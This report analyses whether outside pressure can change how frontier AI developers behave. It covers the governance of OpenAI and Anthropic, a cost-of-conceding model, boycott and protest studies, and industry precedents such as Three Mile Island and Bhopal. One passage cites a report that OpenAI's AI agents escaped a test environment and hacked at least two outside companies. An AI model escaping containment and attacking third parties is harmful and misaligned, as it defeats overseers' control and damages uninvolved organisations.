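# Whether outside pressure can change how large AI developers behave

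## What outside pressure means and what counts as a change

Outside pressure is an attempt by people who do not run a company to change its conduct by making the company worse off if it refuses. This report is about frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the United States these are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). Chinese developers matter here mainly as competitors that American campaigns and laws barely reach.

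A concession is anything a company does, stops doing or promises because of such pressure. The hardest part of identifying one is showing that the pressure caused it, since companies often change their conduct for their own reasons, and both they and their critics have motives to misrepresent why.

### Who decides in each company

None of the five frontier developers works quite like an ordinary listed company, where shareholders elect the directors, the directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive, and an unhappy investor can vote against the board or sell their shares.

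Outside shareholders can embarrass the founders of Meta, Google's parent Alphabet, and SpaceX, but cannot outvote them. The founders of Meta and Alphabet own shares that carry ten votes each, compared with one for an ordinary share. Mark Zuckerberg alone holds a majority of Meta's votes, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held a majority of Alphabet's between them. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which now includes xAI.

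OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit still controls it. Since October 2025 the business has been a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time. When the restructuring closed, the foundation owned 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and other investors and current and former staff the remaining 47%. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026, with Orson Aguilar) explains that the foundation's control comes from a special share, so it could sell its whole stake and still choose the board. OpenAI may also go public. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) reported in June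 that the company, then valued at $852 billion, had taken the first formal step towards a listing but had not set a date.

The weak point is that nearly the same people sit on the boards of the OpenAI Foundation and the company. Zico Kolter, who chairs the foundation's safety committee, is an exception because he is only an observer on the company's board. In September 2026, the foundation added Paul Christiano on the same terms. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) interviewed Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, who thought the foundation's powers were stronger than those in earlier proposals. But she said of directors who serve on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

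Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, listed its shares in November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The buyers got very little say because two single shares control the company, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds one, which carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, holds the other and uses it to elect four of the seven directors. The founders' votes decide the other three seats. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that ordinary holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" that goes to a vote.

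The strength of the trust's majority depends on details such as vacancies and who breaks ties. When Anthropic appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, it announced that directors chosen by the trust now formed a majority of the board. By October 2026 one of the trust's four seats was empty, leaving three trust directors and three others. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that under the company's charter at that time, before the listing, the chief executive broke any tie. The agreement that governs the trust is not public.

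Anthropic's staff also have a formal vote that serves as a check on the trust. The board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for one of the trust's four seats and let employees decide instead, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on that committee. Nasdaq's rules would normally keep an executive off it, but they exempt a company that has a controlling holder, as Reuters explained in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The founders' share lapses once fewer than three of the seven remain. After that, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which slow hostile takeovers and make a board less responsive to shareholders generally.

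The companies that supply money and computing power have fewer votes than their size would suggest. Amazon and Google hold Anthropic stock that is largely non-voting. Their influence comes from the developer's dependence on them. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure in Anthropic's filing. A supplier that cut off computing capacity could probably stop a developer faster than most regulators could. It would also lose an enormous customer and damage its own investment, so there is good reason to doubt that it would try.

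Formal power and real power can come apart, as they did at OpenAI in November 2023. The board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, as it was entitled to do. Employees revolted, investors pressed for his return, and four days later he was back while most of the directors who had removed him were on their way out. (An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, and not a worry about AI safety, had prompted the dismissal.)

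Many demands concern whether a particular model should be released, a narrower question than who sits on the board. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates makes that decision on the advice of an internal safety group. The foundation's safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own thresholds. The position at Anthropic is less clear. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on such questions.

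### Three sources of pressure

*Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2021) surveys who can influence AI companies and identifies nine kinds of actor, from managers and investors to rivals and the media. Judging pressure only requires asking who can withhold something the company needs, which leaves three main groups.

Regulators can withhold legal permission to sell a product, reorganise a business or build a data centre. Courts and prosecutors belong in the same group because they can also forbid things. Employees work inside the company but outside the small group that makes its decisions. They can withhold labour, and a developer cannot quickly replace people who know how to train its models. Members of the public can withhold their business and goodwill. Customers can cancel, neighbours can object to a building, and voters can make their anger known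 to legislators. Journalists and campaign groups have little to withhold, but they matter because they inform the other groups and help them act together.

In practice, the groups influence developers through one another. A leak from staff can lead to a newspaper story, the story can lead to a hearing, and the hearing can give the remaining staff a stronger argument inside the company.

A group can have leverage over AI developers without having a reason to use it. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2025) reviews three histories of technology and sees a "catastrophic mismatch between leverage and interest" among those who could govern AI. He argues that governments outside the European Union have held back from new laws because they fear losing a competitive advantage or driving innovation abroad. Employees have a similar problem, since many own shares in the company they might want to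 restrain. The public has the broadest interest, but its members individually have the least leverage.

### A ladder of change

Concessions differ in how easily a company can take them back. From the easiest to the hardest:

1. A statement. Google featured its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 listing. The words had no legal force, as ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) points out.
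2. A written policy. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lays down how the company assesses the risks of a model and who decides on its release. It is an example of a safety framework, a developer's published rules for which risks it tests for and what it does on finding them. OpenAI wrote the rules and can rewrite them.
3. A practice. In 2018 Google pulled out of Project Maven, a US Defense Department project to classify the content of drone video.
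4. A change of ownership or law that the company cannot undo alone. OpenAI confirmed the foundation's power to appoint and remove directors in a memorandum with California's attorney general, so a vote of the company's board is not enough to end it.

The ladder measures durability, and a durable change can still be a poor one. A company can comply symbolically on every rung except the third, by adopting a policy or creating an office that satisfies its critics without changing its practice. A public benefit charter, for instance, is hard to remove but leaves directors wide room to decide what counts as a benefit. The Not For Private Gain campaigners thought the way OpenAI used its new structure might matter more than the legal terms of the restructuring, and they listed five indicators to watch over the following year.

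The 2021 survey divides the life of an AI system into design, testing, release and operation. Outside pressure that changes none of these stages has not affected any actual system. A critic who wins a new ethics committee can therefore check what it has since delayed, changed or stopped. Lesser changes can still be useful. For example, employees and reporters can compare a published policy with what the company does.

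### Telling whether pressure caused it

Pressure caused a change if the company would otherwise have changed later, less, or not at all. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the pressure, so the judgement has to rest on indirect evidence, some of it much better than the rest.

Timing is the easiest evidence to find and to overrate. Large AI companies are criticized every week, so almost any change will follow some protest. Timing is stronger evidence when the change is abrupt and reverses a recent decision. Altman's return four days after his dismissal clearly meets both conditions, but its timing does not show how much the staff and the investors each contributed, because both were applying pressure at once.

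Internal documents are better evidence, particularly those written when no one expected outsiders to read them. An email in which executives weigh the cost of a boycott is close to direct proof that pressure influenced them. Such documents mostly come out through lawsuits, official inquiries and leaks, often years later, and whoever releases them may have picked the ones that support their case.

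A company's explanation of why it changed is less reliable than a comparison of its first proposal with the final terms, and so is its opponents' explanation. OpenAI describes its restructuring as the outcome of nearly a year of "constructive dialogue" with two attorneys general. Bracy and Aguilar wrote under a headline claiming that campaigners "got California to intervene". Both accounts make the people who give them look good. Not For Private Gain instead listed the differences between the first proposal and the final terms. Such a list shows what changed, but it doesn't establish who caused the changes.

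Comparing a developer with its rivals is the closest thing to a control group. If one developer faces a campaign to publish its test results and another does not, but both begin publishing in the same spring, the campaign probably explains little. A new customer requirement or an industry trend may explain more. If only the first publishes, the case for the campaign is stronger. The comparison fails when the rival publishes to avoid becoming the next target, because the campaign then looks ineffective when it in fact influenced both companies. The comparison also can't settle a question by itself, because there are only five companies and each is under several pressures. In 2020, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft all stopped providing facial recognition to police forces. The 2021 survey credits a mixture of nonprofits, the public, governments and the companies' own managers, and there is no obvious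 way to divide the credit further.

It also matters whether the company wanted the change anyway. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages out of concern about misuse. This seems to have been its own choice, though outsiders might take it for a concession. OpenAI had adopted a charter the year before that made safety a factor in what it published, and its own staff designed the review. Google, by contrast, was already working on Project Maven, and its management withdrew after press coverage and protests by its workers. Pressure is the best explanation there, because a company rarely abandons a project it has chosen unless something has made the project less attractive. In many other cases, a company was already considering a step and pressure determined the date or the wording, so it is more accurate to say that pressure "hastened" or "shaped" the change than that it "caused"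 it.

### The disagreement about what pressure achieves

Some people argue that companies never reform without outside force. In the strictest version of this view, called the threshold argument, a company changes only when pressure threatens its survival. They reason that companies that restrain themselves lose ground to competitors, so good intentions last only until they hurt the business. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test of Anthropic's mission will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". The staged release of GPT-2 and Anthropic's trust count against this view, because the companies placed these limits on themselves with no evident threat to their existence. A defender of the strict view could answer that neither limit had yet done much harm to the company that adopted it.

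Others think companies do respond to pressure, but mostly with public relations. The 2021 survey records the worry that published principles may make companies appear to act in the public interest when they do not. Outsiders often cannot tell the difference because, as Aprill observes, companies do not have to disclose much about how they govern themselves. Google's withdrawal from Project Maven is evidence against the sweeping form of this view, since the company gave up actual work. But it was a single contract at a very large company, so it is little evidence of whether pressure could change the main business.

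The last objection is that pressure does change conduct but falls hardest on the most open developers. A developer that publishes its safety rules and reports its failures gives critics material that a secretive rival does not. The open company is then hurt by both the bad publicity and whatever it concedes, and it may lose customers to the rival. Kreps raises a version of this when she asks whether competition from less restricted Chinese models will lead American developers to loosen the limits on what their own models answer. The objection is strong against a boycott of one company and much weaker against a law that binds every developer in a market, although such a law still leaves them exposed to competitors it doesn't cover.

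## How much pressure it takes: the cost of resisting against the cost of conceding

A company under pressure has to compare two losses. If it gives way, it bears the cost of conceding, which is whatever the demand takes out of the business, including ground lost to rivals. If it refuses, it risks the harm its critics can do. That harm is uncertain, because a campaign may run out of money, a bill may die in committee, or the newspapers may lose interest. In the simplest model, a company concedes when

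p × L > C

Here p is the chance that the pressure continues and takes effect, L is the loss it would then cause, and C is the cost of conceding. The left-hand side, p × L, is the cost of resisting.

Suppose a campaign would cost a company $50 million if it lasted a year, and the managers think there is a 20% chance that it will. The expected cost of resisting is then $10 million. The company would agree to publish a safety report that costs $2 million to prepare, but it would not withdraw a product that earns $30 million. To win the withdrawal, the critics would have to convince the managers that the same campaign had a more than 60% chance of lasting a year.

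### Where the model comes from

Joseph Luders, a scholar at Yeshiva University, developed a version of this model from the American civil rights movement. In *Conclusion*, the last chapter of his book on the movement, Luders (2010) argues that anyone explaining why protests succeed should look at their targets and compare two kinds of costs those targets face, which he calls disruption costs and concession costs.

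In *Vacillators or Resisters?*, Turner and De Fazio set out the four responses that Luders predicts. A target resists when conceding is costly and disruption is slight, and accommodates the movement when the reverse is true. When both costs are low, it follows local custom. When both are high, it vacillates, moving between token concessions, negotiation and repression. We should expect a frontier developer to vacillate when it faces serious pressure over a core demand, one that affects its main business. The simple inequality allows only conceding or resisting, but a company with a lot to lose either way will look for a less costly option. A token concession costs much less than C and may satisfy enough critics to reduce p.

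Baron and Diermeier (2005), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, apply similar reasoning to what they call private politics, meaning attempts by activists and other private groups to change companies directly, without going through government. A campaign in their model is an offer with three parts: a demand, a reward for meeting it and a harm for refusing. The company concedes if

π(xD) + r ≥ π(x0) − h

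where π(xD) is its profit after meeting the demand, π(x0) is its profit if it carries on as before, r is the reward and h is the harm. Moving the terms around gives h + r ≥ π(x0) − π(xD), and the right-hand side is the cost of conceding. Baron and Diermeier also consider activists who may fail to raise the money they need. If s is the chance that they succeed, the condition becomes s × (h + r) ≥ C, which is the basic model with a reward added.

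The reward can be public praise, a seal of approval or a believable promise to leave the company alone. The promise is probably the most valuable of these. If critics would press just as hard after a concession, conceding saves the company nothing, so L should include only the loss that the company can avoid by conceding.

Conceding can also attract further demands. In Baron and Diermeier's model, activists ask more of a company they think likely to yield, and threaten it with more harm. Baron and Diermeier compare a campaign to extortion because it leaves the target worse off whether it concedes or refuses. A company that expects many campaigns may therefore refuse a demand it could meet at little expense, to avoid looking like an easy target. C, the cost of conceding, then includes the later demands that the concession would invite, and outsiders who count only the direct expense will underestimate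 it.

When a company faces a high cost of conceding, critics can sometimes succeed by pressing someone else. The Rainforest Action Network (RAN), an American environmental group, wanted timber companies such as Boise Cascade to stop logging old-growth forests. Shoppers did not buy directly from Boise Cascade, so RAN began with the company's customers. The copy-shop chain Kinko's agreed quickly, as did the hardware chain Lowe's after its larger competitor Home Depot had given in. Each retailer could find other wood and paper at modest cost, but together they threatened to take away a share of Boise Cascade's market, and it agreed to stop. Critics of a frontier AI developer could similarly target businesses that buy its models and could switch to another supplier. This would work less well if every supplier had the same practice.

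Targets do not always act on a comparison of costs. Baron and Diermeier allow for "recalcitrant" targets, which refuse on principle whatever the costs. William Craig, Northern Ireland's minister of home affairs, fits the label in Turner and De Fazio's account. In 1968 civil rights marchers there demanded fair access to public housing and universal suffrage in local elections. Craig risked losing loyalist supporters if he conceded and faced growing disorder if he did not. Luders's scheme predicts that he would vacillate, but he resisted throughout, lost his cabinet post and went on opposing the movement for years. Turner and De Fazio conclude that emotional and ideological costs belong in the calculation.

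Their amendment is important for frontier developers because several have founders whom outside shareholders cannot remove. A chief executive who might lose his job over a falling share price has to weigh what resisting and conceding would each cost the company. A controlling founder can act on conviction, holding out long after conceding would cost the company less, or conceding early because he agrees with the critics.

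### The argument that only a threat to survival works

The threshold argument is a special case of the model, and it's most convincing when it starts from what makes a frontier developer valuable. Investors pay so much for these companies because they expect them to stay at or near the front. If a developer slowed its training while its rivals carried on, that expectation would weaken, and the developer would attract less of the capital, customers and researchers it needs to stay competitive. So conceding could cost a developer nearly its whole value.

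L cannot exceed that value, V, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. If slowing down alone would cost 90% of V, then even a threat to destroy the company works only if the managers think there is more than a 90% chance it will be carried out. A threat to destroy half the company's value fails even if it is certain to be carried out. This condition is stricter than the one the threshold argument usually reaches, since the threat has to be nearly certain as well as fatal.

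The food companies that campaigns persuaded to buy cage-free eggs had to pay a known premium on one ingredient, and a moderate-sized campaign could cost them more than that. Nobody can put a similar limit on what an AI developer could lose by falling behind.

The same arithmetic shows that the threshold argument does not apply to peripheral demands, which a company can meet at a small, bounded cost. Suppose that publishing its test results would cost a developer 0.01% of its value. The developer should agree if it sees a 10% chance that refusing would cost it more than 0.1%, even though a loss that small would not threaten its survival. The argument is therefore much stronger as a claim about core demands than as a general claim about companies.

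Even for core demands, it is an assumption that a developer would lose nearly everything by conceding, and critics can often divide a demand into smaller ones. Delaying one model by a month would do a developer much less harm than giving up the race. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) reports Altman saying that OpenAI paused model training after its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. OpenAI survived, so a developer can slow down somewhat without ruin, though a single pause made for the company's own reasons does not show how much harm a long one would do.

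Competition also raises the cost of resisting. If a few weeks' lead is worth billions of dollars, a court order that delays a data centre by two months, or the loss of a team that competitors are eager to hire, does far more damage than it would in a slower industry. The high stakes in AI therefore raise both the cost of resisting and the cost of conceding. Which rises more depends on whether critics can delay the company, which a week of bad press usually doesn't do.

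The limit on L applies to the company, not to the people who run it. An executive may fear prosecution, dismissal or disgrace, none of which appears in the company's valuation. Pressure on individuals can therefore work where the same pressure on the company would fail, although the founders who are hardest to dismiss are the least exposed to such pressure.

### When a threat produces a fight

A threat to a company's survival may make it fight harder instead of reforming. In audio leaked in 2019, Mark Zuckerberg told Facebook employees that the company would fight if the government tried to break it up, because the threat was existential. He also expected to win in court.

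Whether a company fights depends heavily on how likely it thinks it is to win. Suppose a company worth $100 billion will lose everything unless it accepts a demand that would cost it $80 billion, and it can fight in court for $2 billion. If its lawyers give it an even chance, fighting has an expected cost of $52 billion, the legal bill plus half of the threatened loss, so the company fights. If they put its chances at 10%, the expected cost rises to $92 billion and conceding is cheaper. Conceding becomes the cheaper option once the chance of winning drops below 22%. A defender of the threshold argument can therefore reply that companies fight existential threats only while they think they can win, and that critics should work on lowering that expectation before they try to increase the threatened loss.

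A developer that expects to lose a lawsuit may still fight it, because the case takes years and the company keeps operating in the meantime. The delay is particularly attractive if the developer thinks the next few years will decide the AI race. Penalties that build up during the case, or an order to stop until it is over, would remove much of that advantage.

A break-up is also an odd test of the argument, because Zuckerberg's critics wanted the break-up itself and weren't using it as a threat to win some other change. Conceding would have hurt Facebook about as much as losing, so even a small chance of victory made a fight worthwhile. A threat to survival can produce reform only if the company has a less damaging way to escape it, as when a regulator says "change this practice or lose your licence".

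### How rivals change the cost

So far C has been fixed, but it depends heavily on what competitors do. The table gives invented values for two developers, in billions of dollars. Each developer is worth $100 billion while both race ahead.

| | B slows down | B keeps its pace |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A 90, B 90 | A 40, B 130 |
| **A keeps its pace** | A 130, B 40 | A 100, B 100 |

If A slows down alone, its value falls from 100 to 40, so conceding costs it 60. If both companies slow down together, each loses only 10. Pressure with an expected cost of 15 would therefore not make A slow down alone, but it would be enough to make each company accept a rule that bound them both. The same pressure works in the second case because slowing down together costs each company a sixth as much as slowing down alone.

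Accepting such a rule is easier than keeping it. Once B has slowed down, A could raise its value from 90 to 130 by breaking the rule, so the expected penalty has to be more than 40 to deter it. If A suspects that B is already cheating, the expected penalty has to be more than 60, because A would be slowing down alone. Inspections make it more likely that a company that cheats will be penalized, and they reassure each company that the other is complying.

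Axios describes the choice facing AI developers as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by going ahead. The table does not quite fit, since both companies are worth more when both race. It would fit if the developers also counted a lower risk of disaster, which might make slowing down together worth 110 to each. They would then welcome a binding rule without outside pressure, though each would still gain 20 by breaking it. That may be why some developers ask governments to slow everyone down. A less generous explanation is that they lose nothing by asking until a government agrees.

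Campaigners have a practical reason to press one company at a time, although pressing every company at once seems better on these numbers. Baron and Diermeier point out that a motorist can easily avoid one brand of petrol but can hardly avoid petrol altogether. They suggest that a win against one company may spread, as its competitors change their practices to avoid becoming the next target. The company that has already conceded may help. After the bank Citigroup gave in to RAN, its chief executive, Charles Prince, offered to call Bank of America and JP Morgan Chase, the next two targets, and urge them to make similar changes, and RAN accepted. Citigroup had taken on a cost that its competitors had not, so it had a commercial interest in them doing the same.

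This sequence works for demands that a company can sustain alone for a while. It is much less promising for a demand to slow down, because the first developer to agree would bear most of the 60 before anyone joined it. A law avoids this problem among the companies it covers, but the table still applies to a rival in another country.

### A fine in minutes of revenue

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $128,000 a minute. A $1 million fine equals about eight minutes of that revenue. A fine set as a share of worldwide annual turnover, as under the European Union's AI Act, grows with the company. At the third-quarter rate, annual revenue would be $68 billion, and a 3% fine would be about $2 billion, or 11 days of revenue.

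Revenue gives a sense of scale, but the model compares the fine with the cost of obeying. Suppose that a rule requires Anthropic to hold back a model that would bring in a tenth of its revenue. Each week of delay then costs about $130 million in sales. Suppose also that the company sees a one-in-four chance of being caught and fined if it ignores the rule. The $1 million fine has an expected cost of $250,000, which outweighs a delay of about 20 minutes. The 3% fine has an expected cost of about $510 million and outweighs a delay of nearly four weeks. (These figures overstate the cost of waiting, since some customers would buy later and the company would save the expense of serving them.)

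The small fine can still work when compliance costs little. If the rule only requires a report that takes $200,000 of staff time, an expected fine of $250,000 is enough. A violation may also bring bad publicity, awkward questions from investors and closer attention from other regulators, all of which belong in L. But a legislature that wants to change when companies release models, and not just what they publish about them, needs penalties thousands of times larger or the power to forbid the release.

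### What studies of boycotts and protests found

The best evidence on how much pressure companies can withstand comes from ordinary listed companies, mostly from before the present AI industry existed. King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, studied boycotts that major American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Of the 144 companies, 53 (37%) conceded, according to a summary by Northwestern University's business school, where King teaches, that appears in NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*. Companies were more likely to concede when the boycott received a lot of media attention, and the effect was stronger if their reputation had recently declined. An earlier fall in sales made no significant difference. King concludes that a boycott works mainly by damaging a company's reputation and may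 not need to affect sales.

*The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) measured the fall in share price in 177 cases in which a boycott targeted a company. Over the two days from the announcement, the shares did 0.46% worse on average than predicted from how they had moved with the market beforehand. If the boycott stayed in the news, they fell by an average of 0.7% for each day of national coverage, according to the Kellogg School of Management.

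These losses fell far short of threatening the companies' survival, yet more than a third of the companies in the 2008 study gave in. That is hard to reconcile with the strictest version of the threshold argument, but the cost model explains it easily. For a company worth $852 billion, as OpenAI was in June 2026, a 0.46% loss is about $3.9 billion, which is far more than a safety report would cost but far less than the company would lose by giving up the AI race.

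The 37% figure depends on what the campaigners asked for. In 2001 Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota over an advertisement that it considered racist. Toyota withdrew the advertisement and announced that it would spend 35% more with minority-owned businesses. These were real concessions, but neither affected its carmaking business. Baron and Diermeier's model suggests that campaigners deliberately choose demands that cost companies little. In their worked example, doubling the company's cost per unit of change cuts the activists' best demand to a quarter. The recorded successes therefore come mostly from demands that campaigners thought they could win. They are weak evidence of how a company would respond to a demand to train more slowly. The sample also leaves out boycotts that never reached a national newspaper, which presumably failed more often.

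Protests have a similar effect on investors. Slides from Stanford University (2021) report an average shortfall in share returns of 1.03% for 342 protests that the New York Times covered between 1962 and 1990, measured from 20 trading days before each protest to five days after it. This figure is probably too high, because the shortfall is only 0.40% without the protests that coincided with other company news, such as a lawsuit or an earnings announcement.

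A protest's subject mattered more than its size. Protests over labour or consumer issues were associated with returns about four to five and a half percentage points lower, other things being equal, while crowd size and the number of organisations involved had no clear effect. Each extra paragraph of coverage in the New York Times was associated with returns a further tenth of a point lower. Companies that had already received heavy coverage suffered less, probably because investors learned little new from the protest. King similarly concludes from this work that protests do more damage when they reveal something unexpected. Since frontier developers are in the news every day, this suggests that another march outside the office will worry investors less than a leaked document or a senior resignation.

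In King's boycott study, demonstrations and celebrity support brought more newspaper coverage but did not affect the initial fall in the share price. The choice of target mattered more. Large companies were more vulnerable, while spare financial resources gave some protection. Frontier developers are large, but it is harder to judge whether they have money to spare, given how much they have committed to computing.

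Research on environmental campaigns has examined how companies responded, as well as what happened to their share prices. In *Firm responses to secondary stakeholder action*, Eesley and Lenox (2006) assembled more than 600 actions by outside groups in the United States between 1971 and 2003. They argue that power, legitimacy and urgency depend on the combination of group, request and company, so a group that has power over one company can have none when it asks another for something else. This fits the cost model, in which both L and C change with the demand. Boston College's *What drives firm response to stakeholders?* reports that companies have responded more often to groups with greater financial assets and to requests that the public seems to consider legitimate. Companies were also more likely to agree when a group targeted several of them at once, which is consistent with the payoff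 table.

A group can win concessions without being rich or popular, however. King (2016), in *Reputation, risk, and anti-corporate activism*, points to gay and lesbian employees who won benefits for their partners and to opponents of genetically modified organisms. Both groups were small minorities among the people their targets depended on, yet they obtained significant concessions.

None of these studies shows how a frontier developer would respond, partly because founders have less to fear from a falling share price if shareholders cannot vote them out. A lower price would still hurt their companies, which pay staff in shares and may need to sell more shares to buy computing power. But the pressure would affect the founders more slowly, and they might decide to outlast it. King himself has suggested, in an article from the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, that companies might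 do better to "wait it out" now that so many campaigns are competing for attention.

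## What forced reform looked like in other industries

Studies of boycotts usually follow a company for days or months, which is too short to show whether a concession lasts. The six cases below ran for years or decades. They come from the car, electricity, chemical, shoe, food and social media industries, and writers on AI policy already use several of them as precedents.

### General Motors and the 1966 safety law

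In the mid-1960s road crashes killed about 50,000 Americans a year, and carmakers mostly blamed drivers. Ralph Nader, then a little-known lawyer, argued in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) that manufacturers knew how to make crashes less deadly and chose not to spend the money. His opening chapter attacked the Corvair, a small General Motors car that he said was prone to go out of control in turns.

GM made things much worse for itself by hiring private detectives to look into the personal life of Ralph Nader, who had criticised its cars in his book Unsafe at Any Speed. In March 1966 its president, James Roche, apologised at a Senate hearing. That September, ten months after the book came out, President Johnson signed a law requiring the federal government to set safety standards for all new cars.

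GM was never in danger of failing, as it sold about half the cars in the country and had just earned a record profit of about $2 billion. It didn't really concede either, because Congress forced it to change. Complying was fairly cheap because seat belts and collapsible steering columns already existed, and every competitor had to install them too.

The law has lasted. The US road-safety agency estimates that vehicle safety technology saved about 613,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, though seat belts accounted for more than half of those, and people also had to be persuaded to wear them. Carmakers kept fighting individual rules, and almost thirty years passed between the government's first airbag proposal and airbags in every new car. In 2015, GM agreed to pay $900 million to settle a criminal case over its failure to disclose a faulty ignition switch linked to 124 deaths.

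The case is an awkward model for campaigners. Nader might have received far less attention without the detectives. And in 1972 the same agency tested the early Corvair and found that it handled about as well as comparable cars, so the campaign succeeded even though its best-known example was doubtful.

The comparison between car safety and AI is weakest on the remedy. Congress could require equipment, such as seat belts, that engineers understood and inspectors could test by crashing cars. No equivalent safety measure exists for general-purpose AI models.

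### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation but frightened the country, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stopped licensing new reactors for about a year. A presidential commission and a large protest movement were also pressing the industry. Every operator had reason to fear that another accident at any plant would close every plant.

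By December 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, nuclear plant operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, whose title refers to the operators' shared predicament, draws on more than a hundred interviews. It describes safety practices before the accident as appalling and INPO as a powerful force for change afterward.

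INPO sends teams to each plant and grades what they find. The public does not see the grades, but the heads of other nuclear companies do, and a bad one is embarrassing. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls this an unusually effective case of self-regulation and stresses INPO's close links with the industry's mutual insurer. It also describes how INPO got a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer fired by leaking damning information to the NRC. INPO can end an executive's career and has a federal regulator behind it, which makes it much stronger than a voluntary code.

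The government also changed its own practice. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* describes stringent new inspections and new standards for training operators, so INPO was not solely responsible for the improvements that followed. American reactors produced less than 60% of their potential output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, partly because they had fewer unplanned shutdowns. Operators had a commercial reason to keep the reforms going, because a reactor earns nothing while it is switched off.

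The improvement was uneven. In *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, counted 389 high-priority safety improvements that operators said they had made but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had not verified. It found another 76 still missing at no fewer than 62 plants. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces whatever safety culture the industry had to the protest movements against new plants. The accident then brought more regulation and stronger enforcement, which a Republican Congress attacked in the 1990s.

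Of the six cases, this one best supports the threshold argument, because the industry feared for its existence and reorganised itself within nine months. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that frontier developers face a similar collective risk, since one catastrophe could ruin all their reputations. But most nuclear operators of the time sold electricity in separate territories, so they could help another company run its plant safely without losing customers. Frontier developers compete for the same customers and researchers, and much of what they would need to share is commercially valuable.

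### Chemical makers after Bhopal

In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked toxic gas that killed thousands of people. Union Carbide, the American company that controlled the plant, settled with the Indian government for $470 million in 1989. By then it had sold off large businesses while fighting a hostile takeover. Other chemical makers faced opposition from neighbours and new laws, including a 1986 act of Congress that required plants to publish how much of each toxic chemical they released.

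The industry's main response was Responsible Care, a set of management codes that the American chemical trade association made compulsory for its members. In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) dates it to 1989 and attributes it to the industry's poor public image. Jennifer Nash, who surveyed such codes, found that trade associations typically impose them in industries that people consider untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. The chemical makers may also have been trying to get ahead of legislation. In *Management-Based Strategies*, Coglianese and Nash (2006) point out that Responsible Care had much in common with the accident rules that Congress soon added to the Clean Air Act.

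Outsiders could use the published emissions to check whether the programme worked. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members with chemical companies that had not joined. After adjusting for plant size and type, they found that members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. Later research that weighted air pollution by its toxicity also found no benefit from membership.

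Lenox's explanation is that all chemical companies benefit from a better industry reputation, but each pays for its own clean-up. A company can therefore join Responsible Care, benefit from the better image and leave the expense to others. The worst polluters have the most to gain from doing so. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, which INPO had but Responsible Care lacked.

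The pressure may still have worked. Lenox told Duke University's student newspaper that the industry as a whole had been getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. The trade association replied that it had since replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). These changes address part of the criticism, but they came thirteen years into the programme.

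AI developers also have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, founded in 2023, but a researcher could not repeat King and Lenox's test on it. King and Lenox had thousands of plants, a large group of non-members and emissions figures that the law required. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and there is no agreed measure of how safe their models are.

### Nike and its suppliers

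Nike did not own the Asian factories that made its shoes, and for years it said that conditions there were the contractors' responsibility. Labour activists began publishing evidence of very low pay in Indonesia in the early 1990s. In 1996 a magazine published a photograph of a Pakistani boy stitching a Nike football. The next year someone leaked an inspection report that Nike had commissioned, which described dangerous chemical fumes at a factory in Vietnam.

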